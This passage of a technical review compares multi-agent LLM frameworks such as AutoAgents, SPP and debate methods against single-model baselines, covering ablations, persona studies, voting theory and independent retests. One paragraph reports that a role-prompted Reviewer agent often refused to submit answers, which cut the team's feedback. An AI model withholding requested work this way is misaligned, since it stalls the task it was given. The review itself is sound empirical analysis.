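For the trivia stories, standard prompting takes one call and AutoAgents takes about 19, on the middle estimate for a four-step plan. AutoAgents gained 7.4 points, or 7.4 / 18 = 0.41 points per extra call. The lowest and highest estimates, 11 and 37 calls, give 0.74 and 0.21. Self-Refine lost 0.7 points with two extra calls, or 0.35 points per extra call. SPP gained 5.3 points with no extra calls, so its ratio is undefined.

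SPP also uses a single call, so it is the more useful baseline for judging AutoAgents. AutoAgents gains 2.1 points over SPP with 18 extra calls, or 0.12 points per call. Over 100 stories, that is 1,800 extra calls for about 10 more correct answers, or roughly 170 calls for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a correct answer matters, so a paper should report the accuracy and the number of calls as well as the ratio.

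Calls vary in length, so running time is sometimes a better measure than the number of calls. Yuan and colleagues timed each method on the trivia task with Llama-3.1-70B on their own hardware. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Score (%) | Time (seconds) | Gain over standard prompting (points) | Points per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 56.4 | 441 | – | – |
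| Chain-of-thought | 63.2 | 629 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| SPP | 58.0 | 822 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Self-Refine | 60.8 | 1,098 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| AutoAgents | 69.6 | 1,304 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| EvoAgent | 74.5 | 1,210 | 18.1 | 1.4 |

AutoAgents made 19 times as many calls as a direct answer but took only about three times as long, perhaps because many of its calls are short compared with writing a whole story. SPP makes a single call but took almost twice as long as a direct answer because its reply is longer. Chain-of-thought gained the most points per extra minute. Going from chain-of-thought to AutoAgents added 6.4 points for about 11 more minutes, or 0.6 points per minute. A single model could have used those minutes to generate several more chains of thought and take a vote, but this comparison did not test that.

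### What a fair comparison holds constant

To test whether AutoAgents' roles and messages help a model write the trivia stories, researchers should run both the framework and the single model themselves, using the same model version, temperature, system message and stories. The single model's prompt should include any useful advice from the framework's prompts, such as settling the answers before writing the story. Otherwise the test measures the effect of the advice along with that of the roles.

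The scoring program should read only the final story from the single model and from the team. If researchers publish the result for every question, other people can calculate paired errors and account for the grouping of questions into stories. Equal computation is the hardest condition to meet, because the single model should get as much as the team, to use on longer reasoning or a vote. Yuan and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same but let the amount of computation vary. Fixed budgets of thinking tokens, which Tran and Kiela used, are one way to control it.

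## What happens when roles, planners or observers are removed

The comparisons so far set a whole framework against a single model, so they cannot show which part of the framework produced a gain. In an ablation, researchers remove one part, run the rest on the same questions and compare the scores.

The change in score after removing a part measures what that part adds when all the others are present. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may not lower the score, although removing both would. Removing an agent usually also removes its model calls and the text it would have written, so a lower score may only reflect less computation. For this reason, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, call a component "load-bearing" only if removing it reproducibly lowers performance while the number of calls and the available information stay the same. A part can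 also raise a team's score without making the team better than a single model. For example, a reviewer might only fix errors that a model working alone would not have made.

### AutoAgents without its parts

Chen and colleagues ran their ablation on the last 20 of their 100 trivia stories. Each story has five questions, so one answer changes the score by one percentage point.

| Version of AutoAgents | Score (%) | Fewer correct answers than the full system |
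|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.0 | – |
| Without dynamic memory | 89.0 | 1 |
| Without collaborative refinement | 88.0 | 2 |
| Without self-refinement | 87.0 | 3 |
| Without observers | 87.0 | 3 |

Chen and colleagues treat the three-point drop as proof that the observers are essential. Even if the version without observers lost three answers and gained none, which is the clearest result these totals allow, three random differences would all favor the same version one time in four. All four removals lowered the score, but the four comparisons share one run of the full system. If that run was lucky by two or three answers, every removal would look harmful.

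The choice of stories affected the score more than removing any component did. AutoAgents scored 82.0% on all 100 stories, with 410 of 500 answers correct. If the 90 correct answers in the ablation come from the same run, it got 320 of 400 answers right on the other 80 stories, or 80.0%. That is ten points lower than on the 20 ablation stories, a gap more than three times the largest effect in the table.

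The same table lists standard prompting at 74.6%, exactly its score on the full 100 stories. That score is the average of two runs on 500 questions (75.6% and 73.6%), while one run on 100 questions can only produce a whole-number percentage. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the full-set figure, so the 15.4-point gain in the ablation table would compare AutoAgents on 20 stories with a baseline on 100. The 7.4-point gain on the full set is the better estimate.

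Chen and colleagues also show that the observers' comments can change who is on the team. When asked for a Tetris game, the Planner on its own proposed only programmers. After the observers commented, it added experts in game design, interface design and testing. The fuller team may well be useful for software, but it is less clear what it would add for a trivia story, since one agent can supply all the facts.

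No version of AutoAgents ran without the Planner, and none kept the plan while dropping the role descriptions.

### Answering without a plan

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested planning separately. Ten models answered questions with no plan, with a free-form plan that the same model wrote beforehand, and with the planning feature of CrewAI, a popular role-based framework that requires plans in a strict format. The table gives results for four of the models on GSM8K and on 100 competition maths problems.

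| Model | GSM8K: no plan (%) | Free-form (%) | CrewAI (%) | Competition maths: no plan (%) | Free-form (%) | CrewAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 25.0 | 37.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.4 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

A free-form plan helped Llama-3.1-8B, but neither kind of plan helped the two strongest models. CrewAI's planning made Claude Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long. Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the losses among weaker models to formatting failures, which fits some of those models. Qwen-7B, for example, broke the required format on 84.7% of the GSM8K questions. But GPT-4.1 never broke it and still lost 13.5 points on GSM8K and 26 on competition maths.

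These are single problems, which give a planner less to divide than a trivia story with five unrelated questions.

### Fixed and detailed personas in SPP

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested two variants of SPP. One of them, SPP-Fixed-Persona, allows only two participants, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", so the model cannot invent specific personas such as "Film Expert" or "Jay Chou Fan". Averaged over runs with and without the system message, it scored 72.9% against SPP's 79.9% on the five-question trivia stories, 75.9% against 84.7% on the ten-question stories, 38.1% against 79.0% on Codenames and 64.3% against 68.3% on the logic puzzles. Wang, Mao and colleagues conclude that specific personas work better than general ones.

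Much of the gap arose because GPT-4, when given the fixed personas, often stopped before it gave a final answer, as Llama 2 had done with ordinary SPP. Wang, Mao and colleagues counted these cases, so we can estimate how the fixed personas did when the model finished. The estimate below assumes that unfinished replies scored zero and that the unfinished tasks were of average difficulty.

| Task | System message | Unfinished replies | Fixed personas (%) | Fixed personas, finished replies only (%) | SPP (%) |
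|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 5 questions | yes | 18 of 100 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Trivia, 5 questions | no | 0 of 100 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | yes | 16 of 100 | 70.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | no | 1 of 100 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Codenames | yes | 37 of 50 | 10.1 | 38.8 | 82.5 |
| Codenames | no | 4 of 50 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Logic puzzles | yes | 11 of 200 | 63.3 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
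| Logic puzzles | no | 15 of 200 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 70.4 |

On the five-question stories and the logic puzzles, a generic "Expert" did as well as the specific participants SPP invents whenever the model finished. SPP kept a lead of one or two points on the ten-question stories and about four on Codenames without the system message. The Codenames estimate with the system message is based on only 13 games. Inventing specific participants made GPT-4 more dependable, since it never stopped early with ordinary SPP, but there is much less evidence that it made GPT-4 more knowledgeable.

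SPP-Profile adds a step in which the model describes each participant before the discussion starts. It describes a Math Expert, for example, as good at maths games, arithmetic and long-term planning. SPP-Profile scored slightly below SPP on all four tasks, with 79.1% and 83.0% on the two trivia tasks, 76.7% on Codenames and 64.8% on the logic puzzles. Wang, Mao and colleagues infer that a persona's name is probably enough.

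The AutoAgents ablation table also includes SPP-Profile, which scores 74.0% against 84.4% for SPP. That 10.4-point gap is on the last 20 stories, compared with 0.8 points on all 100. Because the gap differs so much between the two sets, the 20-story test provides little evidence about the one-to-three-point effects of observers and memory.

### Roles on their own

Neither variant removes personas altogether, and Wang, Mao and colleagues call for experiments that do. The largest test of a bare persona is *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), which used 162 personas, 112 of them occupations and 50 of them relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Nine open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. They answered each question with no persona, with a persona for the model ("You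 are a lawyer") and with a persona for the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer").

No persona was significantly better than having none, and some were worse. Matching the persona to the subject, such as using a lawyer persona for law questions, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over a mismatched persona.

Picking the best of the 162 personas for each question after seeing the results raises accuracy a great deal, but this is close to giving the model 162 attempts at a four-option question. When Zheng and colleagues picked the persona beforehand, their best methods were only slightly better than a random choice, and for Qwen2.5-72B they were worse. A planner that invents experts for a new question has the same problem, because it has to choose them before anyone knows the answer.

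MMLU is multiple-choice, but the 2026 test of GPT-4.1-mini in four roles on TriviaQA suggests that open questions do not change the picture much.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona it gave the correct answer, 35/36, but as a maths expert it counted nine outcomes below 3 when there is only one.

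The personas had mixed effects on MT-bench, the set of open-ended questions on which Chen and colleagues compared AutoAgents with GPT-4. A language-model judge gave higher marks (out of ten) for extracting information (+0.65), science and engineering (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), and lower marks for coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and maths (−0.10). Hu, Rostami and Thomason attribute the gains to format and tone rather than added knowledge. Format and tone could also explain some of AutoAgents' success with its judges. In models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, any persona raised the marks for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it fitted the question, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the persona's identity.

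*Principled Personas* (2025) is more favourable to expert personas, reporting that they often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Irrelevant persona details such as a name or favourite colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

### Roles inside a team

Assigning a role might not help a single model but still help a team by making its members behave differently from one another. Few experiments isolate this effect. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) notes that designers often assign roles together with backgrounds, stances or styles of behaviour, so several things change at once.

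Yang, Thakur and colleagues removed the roles from a team of three agents, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all played by the same model. The team works through up to six cycles on competition maths or university science problems. In the role-free version, all three agents receive the same instruction: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The number of agents, their order and the call budget stay the same.

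Without roles, the agents mostly stopped dividing the work, and each gave its own answer. The team's first submitted answer was no less accurate. When that answer was wrong, the team without roles corrected it more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and test. This was because the Reviewer in the team with roles often refused to submit an answer, so that team received less feedback. On 400 problems with gemma-4, the team with roles corrected 19.8% of its failures. When the researchers kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every cycle, it corrected 61.3%.

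That feedback came from an evaluator that knew the right answer, so the correction rates have the same flaw as the early self-correction studies that used an answer key. Someone with an unanswered question has no such evaluator. The first-answer result still applies to them, and it is the relevant one for choosing between a team with roles and a team without.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested the effect of personas on debate in 23 small open-weight models, using 100 questions each from arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, either without personas or with the three personas that the model represented internally as most different from one another. The average score was 84.4% without personas and 81.9% with them. When they varied how different the personas were, three near-identical ones lowered the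 score most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. More varied teams recovered part of this loss on the knowledge questions.

These personas represented unusual styles of thinking, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in koans, and the models were small. A persona with relevant expertise, such as a film expert answering a film question, could do better. The results still count against the idea that a team benefits simply from having different characters.

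Some 2026 experiments found that roles helped, but in each case the role came with more than a name. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three different models and three debate roles. Every model first tried out for every role, all the models scored the attempts, and the model with the highest score took the role. On 448 GPQA questions, this reached 59.15% accuracy in one style of debate and 66.29% in another. The best results with one model in all the roles were 54.24% and 58.93%, respectively.

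The roles were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from choosing between models. The try-outs also produced nine attempts per question and up to 27 scores before the debate began, so the method had more chances to find a good answer than the teams it beat.

Orogat and colleagues tested the name of a role separately from its working methods. They had GPT-4o-mini build prediction models for several datasets and measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives found. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, the score was 41.9 whether GPT-4o-mini was given no role or the role of data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. A procedure written by an expert raised the score to 96.0 without a role. Adding a job title to the procedure raised it to 100.0, but across the four classification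 datasets the titles changed the score by between −2.7 and +4.0 points.

*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a multi-agent system that answers questions from public datasets. In tests with five models, judges preferred the full system to a version without the analysis agent in 76% to 100% of comparisons, and to a version without the agent that finds the data in 79.5% to 98%. The system needs both agents' work to produce its report. A "History Expert" that recalls facts from the same model does no comparable work, unless it can search for something the model does not know.

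### Two explanations of the trivia gains

SPP and AutoAgents beat standard prompting on the trivia stories. Wang, Mao and colleagues believe the role helps the model retrieve knowledge it would otherwise miss, and they show cases in which a "Film Expert" correctly answered a question that the plain "Expert" got wrong. The improvement may instead come from the discussion making the model answer each question separately before it starts the story. If so, a plain list of answers would work as well without the personas.

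Most of the evidence suggests that the gain comes from the discussion rather than the personas. A generic expert did nearly as well as the invented cast in the runs it finished, and longer descriptions of the experts added nothing. In other tests, personas alone rarely improve factual accuracy. If a fitting persona helped the model recall facts, it should also help with a single question, where choosing the right expert is easiest. But all the prompts scored about the same on single questions.

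One result fits the discussion explanation poorly. If writing the story distracts the model from the questions, standard prompting should do worse with more questions, but it scored slightly higher with ten than with five. The published Film Expert examples are also real successes, though a few hand-picked examples could reflect chance differences between two replies.

An experiment with four prompts could separate the explanations. Two prompts would mention no personas, and two would assign experts that fit the questions. In each pair, one prompt would ask for the story immediately, and the other would ask for a numbered list of answers before the story.

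| Prompt | Score if roles retrieve knowledge | Score if answering first does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | low | low |
| Fitting experts, then story | high | low |
| List of answers, then story | low | high |
| Fitting experts, list of answers, then story | high | high |

The experts in the second prompt must not discuss the questions, because that prompt is meant to leave out the discussion format. A fifth prompt with badly matched experts, such as a chef and a plumber for questions about film and music, would test whether the experts need to suit the questions. The scoring program should check the list as well as the story, because a model can know an answer and still leave it out of the story.

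The 100 ten-question stories contain 1,000 questions in total, enough to detect a gap as large as the one found with SPP. Testing five prompts on these stories takes 500 model calls, while a single run of AutoAgents on them would take about 1,900.

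## What theory says extra calls and messages can add

The ablations leave it unclear why extra model calls should improve an answer. Theory gives fairly exact results for two simplified cases. In one, a system collects several answers and takes a vote, as self-consistency does. In the other, agents pass messages, and an agent that reads only the messages is compared with one that reads everything.

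### When a vote beats one answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, five samples are independent of each other, and every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer. The vote is right if at least three samples are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which sum to 0.683. Five calls therefore gain about eight percentage points over one. For p = 0.4 the result falls to 0.317, because voting favours the more likely answer, whether it is right or wrong.

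This calculation is a case of the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, vote independently and choose between two options. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Voting works better on open questions because wrong samples can split among several answers. If wrong samples never gave the same answer, two correct samples out of five would be enough to win, and a model with p = 0.4 would win at least 66% of its votes instead of 32%. The value of self-consistency therefore depends on how often wrong samples give the same answer.

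### Copies of one model share their errors

If all five samples are always right together or wrong together, a model that is right 60% of the time still scores 60% after the vote. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the cases in between. With probability ρ, every sample copies a single draw, and otherwise the samples are independent. For a model with p = 0.6, their formula gives these scores:

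| Chance ρ that all samples copy one draw | Vote of 5 samples (%) | Vote of very many samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 66.2 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 64.1 | 80 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 60 |

Samples from one model are separate draws for a given question, but they all have the same chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of five samples raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.1% and lowers it on the hard half to 16.3%, for an average of 57.7%. Voting makes the model slightly less accurate here, even though a single sample is right more often than not.

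Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 hard questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses.

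Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong samples from one model give the same answer. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched off, with eight samples per question. With the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, pairs of wrong answers matched 65.0% of the time without reasoning and 77.1% with it. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33.3%. On 500 competition maths problems with open-ended answers, the rates were 37.9% and 50.9%. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten such comparisons.

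Reasoning models should therefore gain less from voting on the questions they tend to miss, but they also miss fewer. With reasoning on, the average share of questions that fewer than half of the samples got right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on the maths problems, where a vote of eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between a single sample's accuracy and 100%, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

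### Mixing different models

A team could use different models to make its errors less alike, but the benefit is limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed.

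A rough formula in *Odds Law* (2026) converts such overlap into a number of independent voters:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, matching their estimate. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

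An average correlation doesn't show how many questions every model misses. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system that picks one of its members' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems wrong, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted less than half as many of these shared failures. This limit doesn't apply to a mixture-of-agents aggregator when it writes an answer that none of the proposers gave.

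Choosing the right model for each question could often beat the best single model, but that gain is hard to achieve. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions, a gap of 4.4 points. Chen tried four programs that predicted which model to trust for each question. The best one closed about 9% of the gap, a result too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

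### Many short attempts or one long one

A vote also has to be more accurate than one longer chain of thought that uses the same number of tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the error that remains after voting over very many samples, because the samples share failures, with the error that remains after one agent has thought for as long as is useful. With a large enough token budget, the method with the lower remaining error is the better choice.

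*Let Me Think!* (2025) proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that there are problems about connections in a network that one sufficiently long chain can solve, but where a majority vote over many short chains does hardly better than a coin toss. Each short chain stops before it has followed the connections, so combining the votes adds almost no information. A houses puzzle with many clues could behave similarly if the model had to answer after checking only two of them.

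### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela argue that a team should not beat a single agent that has the same reasoning budget and makes perfect use of its context. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to the single agent, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The argument goes as follows:

1. The messages are a function of the context, M = g(C), possibly with some randomness. Someone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M.
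2. Mutual information, I(Y; C), measures how much seeing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing cannot increase it, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
3. Let Pₑ(C) be the lowest error rate that any method can achieve by reading C, and Pₑ(M) the lowest from reading M.
4. Take any method that answers from M. A reader of C can generate M with the same function g, then apply the same method, and will make errors at the same rate.
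5. The best method for C is therefore at least as good as the best method for M:

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

The puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cora shows how a message can lose information. Suppose a planner's message to a solver includes the clues that Ana plays the piano and lives directly to the left of Ben, but omits the clue that the drummer lives in house 1. Four arrangements then fit: one with the violinist in house 1, one with the violinist in house 2, and two with the violinist in house 3. If the four are equally likely, the solver's best guess is house 3, which is wrong half the time, while a perfect reader of the original puzzle is never wrong.

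In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that a team with unlimited messages can reproduce any single agent exactly, because its messages can repeat the whole context without losing anything. Any difference between the two must then come from what the messages leave out.

The argument also requires that agents have no source of information outside C. If one agent searches the web, its message can contain a fact that the single agent never saw, and step 1 fails. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to debate in which each round works only from the outputs of the previous one, so no round can contain more information about the evidence than the round before it. The paper makes an exception for rounds in which agents consult the evidence again. In ordinary debate, agents keep the question in their context throughout. For a puzzle, the question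 is all the evidence, so later rounds need not lose any information.

### Ideal readers and real models

Pₑ is the error rate of an ideal reader, who extracts everything the text implies. The same inequality applies to a single model's chain of thought. The model generates its reasoning from the question, so the reasoning adds no information about the answer, and an ideal reader could skip it. But written reasoning more than tripled PaLM's score on grade-school maths problems, so the inequality doesn't rule out gains from messages between agents either.

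Written steps add computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans in the mathematical sense but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for readers with limited computation.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two sources of error:

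error rate = lowest error rate possible with the available information + extra error from using that information badly

Checking a plan against information already received can reduce only the extra error, which is the error above the lowest possible rate. Consulting a new source can also reduce the lowest rate itself. In the houses puzzle, the clues determine the answer, so the lowest rate is zero and every mistake is extra error. A second agent could help by working through the clues again. In trivia, the lowest rate is above zero if the model never learned a fact it needs, and only a new source can reduce it.

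Tran and Kiela's result therefore shows that passing messages creates no information, but it doesn't show that a single pass through the context uses the available information well. The inequality also has no term for tokens, so their fixed token budget is a separate condition. That condition matters because a team allowed to use more tokens can do computation that the single agent did not.

### When one agent reads badly

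To model imperfect reading, Tran and Kiela replace C with a degraded version, C̃, in which some of the relevant information is missing or hard to recover. The inequality still guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but it doesn't determine whether C̃ or M is more informative. A team could therefore outperform a single agent if its messages preserve more of the relevant information than the single agent takes in, and Tran and Kiela observed this in their tests under heavy corruption.

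This allowance favors the team, because it derives the messages from the undamaged context. In practice, the agent that writes a message is also a model that may misread its text. For the team to read better, something must make its agents more accurate, such as giving each one a shorter text.

Yu and colleagues express the trade-off for a single message as

gain from the message = context removed − β × useful information lost

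where β is larger for models that make better use of a long, cluttered context. Stronger models should thus gain less from summaries and lose more from omissions. But β stands for a general capability, so the formula is better at explaining a result than at predicting one.

Anchan and Sen's model makes a testable prediction. A single agent's context grows with each step, which raises its chance of error (the "attention tax"). A fresh agent starts with a short summary but loses something in the transfer (the "handoff tax"). If errors rise steadily with length, a chain of agents that hands over after every step beats the single agent once the number of steps exceeds

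2 × (h + λs) / (λk)

where h is the loss per handoff, λ the rise in error per token of context, s the length of the summary and k the number of tokens that each step adds. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger of transactions, with h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400. The result is 21.5, so the single agent is better for up to 21 transactions. If λ is zero, the single agent never loses, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

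They then measured these costs for gpt-oss-20b on such ledgers. The measurements implied a crossover at 10 steps, and agents that each handled five steps beat the single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 steps, so they did not check whether the single agent wins below the crossover.

A trivia question or a logic puzzle usually fits in a few hundred tokens, too short for the model to lose much attention to prompt length. In another of their tests, the same model's arithmetic error rate was 5.5% with a prompt of about 100 tokens and 6.0% when irrelevant text lengthened it to about 63,000. However, the model omitted the required answer format more often as the prompt grew, and did so in 25.5% of the longest runs.

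### Speed, messages and total tokens

A team can also save time by dividing a long text. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) analyse a text of length N split equally among w agents. They count the total number of tokens the agents generate, the number of messages, and the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, which approximates the running time. The entries below show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

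| Task | Total tokens | Running time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry | w | constant | constant |
| Track a running state | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Follow k linked facts | w × k | k | k |

Looking up an entry is easy to divide, since only the agent that holds the entry has to report it. Tracking a state, such as whether a string of 1,024 digits contains an even or odd number of 1s, requires agents to combine their results. If 32 agents each check 32 digits and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, they finish in about 37 steps instead of 1,024. The total number of tokens does not fall, and the agents have to exchange more messages as their number grows.

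Voting cannot replace these exchanges. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each voter reads the whole string but writes a chain of length only proportional to log N, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with a power of N.

Extra agents give no such speed-up in the worst case when each fact is needed to find the next. If a question asks which river runs through the birthplace of *Frankenstein*'s author, the agent with the facts about rivers has to wait until another agent identifies London, and that agent has to wait for the name Mary Shelley. Adding agents lets the team hold more text, but it uses more tokens because each agent checks its own part at every step.

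A single agent that plays each member in turn can also match any such team with the same total number of tokens, up to a constant factor. The theory assumes that models always find the right place in their context, so it leaves out the difficulty of attending to a long context, which might make a divided text easier to read. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, agents that passed partial answers to each other generally beat a majority vote on tasks that required following linked facts, and their lead grew with the number of links. The vote sometimes won with four links, the fewest tested, probably because each exchange gave the agents another chance to make a mistake.

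## Independent tests against stronger single-model baselines

A team of models could in theory beat a single model, and the developers of multi-agent frameworks reported gains, but often against a short prompt or scores copied from an earlier paper. Since 2024, other researchers have rerun these teams beside single models that had a better prompt, a vote over several samples, or tools of their own. Some of these researchers were also promoting a new method, so their most trustworthy comparisons are often between two systems they had not built.

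### A worked example against a discussion

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, suspected that multi-agent teams had outperformed single models because the single models were poorly prompted. They tested GPT-3.5 on 100 commonsense questions, 100 GSM8K problems and 460 logic questions from FOLIO-wiki, in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. They ran each method with and without a worked example in the prompt.

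They tested three kinds of discussion: the debate of Du and colleagues; MAD, in which two agents must take opposing sides before a judge; and their own design, CMD, which splits six agents into groups. In CMD, agents read full explanations from their own group but only the answers of the other groups. The table gives the average of the three test scores.

| Method | Without an example (%) | With an example (%) |
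|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| Debate, 3 agents | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Debate, 6 agents | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| MAD, 3 agents | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| CMD, 6 agents | 70.8 | 74.5 |

Without an example, three debaters beat the single agent by about four points. With an example, the single agent had the highest average. The example helped it most on GSM8K, where its score rose from 69% to 83%, while the three debaters went from 78% to 81%. A discussion and a good example may therefore provide some of the same benefit. Because the sets were small, a four-point difference is less than two standard errors. The results are better evidence that the two approaches perform about equally than that either one is better.

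Wang and colleagues also looked at questions that the single agent got right and the team got wrong. Sometimes the judge picked the wrong side, but more often an agent with the right answer abandoned it after reading the others' replies.

A worked example may not make the strongest baseline for newer models, since Pushkin and colleagues found that examples can lower their scores.

### Five debate methods against chain-of-thought

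A year later, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks, five on knowledge, two on maths and two on programming, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They used each method's published code but adjusted the number of rounds so that every method made about six calls per question, while the chain-of-thought baseline made one.

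The debate methods won 16 of the 180 comparisons with chain-of-thought, tied 73 and lost 91. Zhang and colleagues counted a tie when three runs of each method showed no statistically significant difference. Some wins and losses might become ties on another set of questions, but losses outnumbered wins by more than five to one. Changing the number of agents or rounds made little difference.

The scores for GPT-4o-mini help explain why earlier papers found gains:

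| Method | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | Competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.7 | 62.8 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 83.8 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
| Debate (Du and colleagues) | 74.7 | 62.8 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| Multi-Persona | 75.5 | 60.5 | 68.1 | 90.9 | 51.9 |
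| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 61.2 | 80.1 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 62.2 | 81.1 | 93.6 | 69.4 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 92.7 | 64.5 |

In this model's 45 comparisons across all nine benchmarks, the debate methods beat a direct answer more than 30 times but beat chain-of-thought only five times. A paper that compared debate only with direct answers would report a real and fairly consistent gain, but adding a one-sentence chain-of-thought instruction to the prompt can give a larger one.

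Self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible. Two debate methods beat it by one or two points on competition maths, and ChatEval beat it on a set of exam questions. Multi-Persona, which Wang and colleagues tested as MAD, did worst again. It scored 21 points below chain-of-thought on competition maths, apparently because an agent that must disagree will also argue against right answers.

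The published code does not control for whether prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. If a framework's prompts do not ask for it, its agents start from weaker answers than the chain-of-thought baseline does. That could explain some of the losses on MMLU, where the wording of the prompt mattered most. If so, the frameworks would be easy to improve, but the improvement would not come from the agents exchanging messages.

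### Teams of different models

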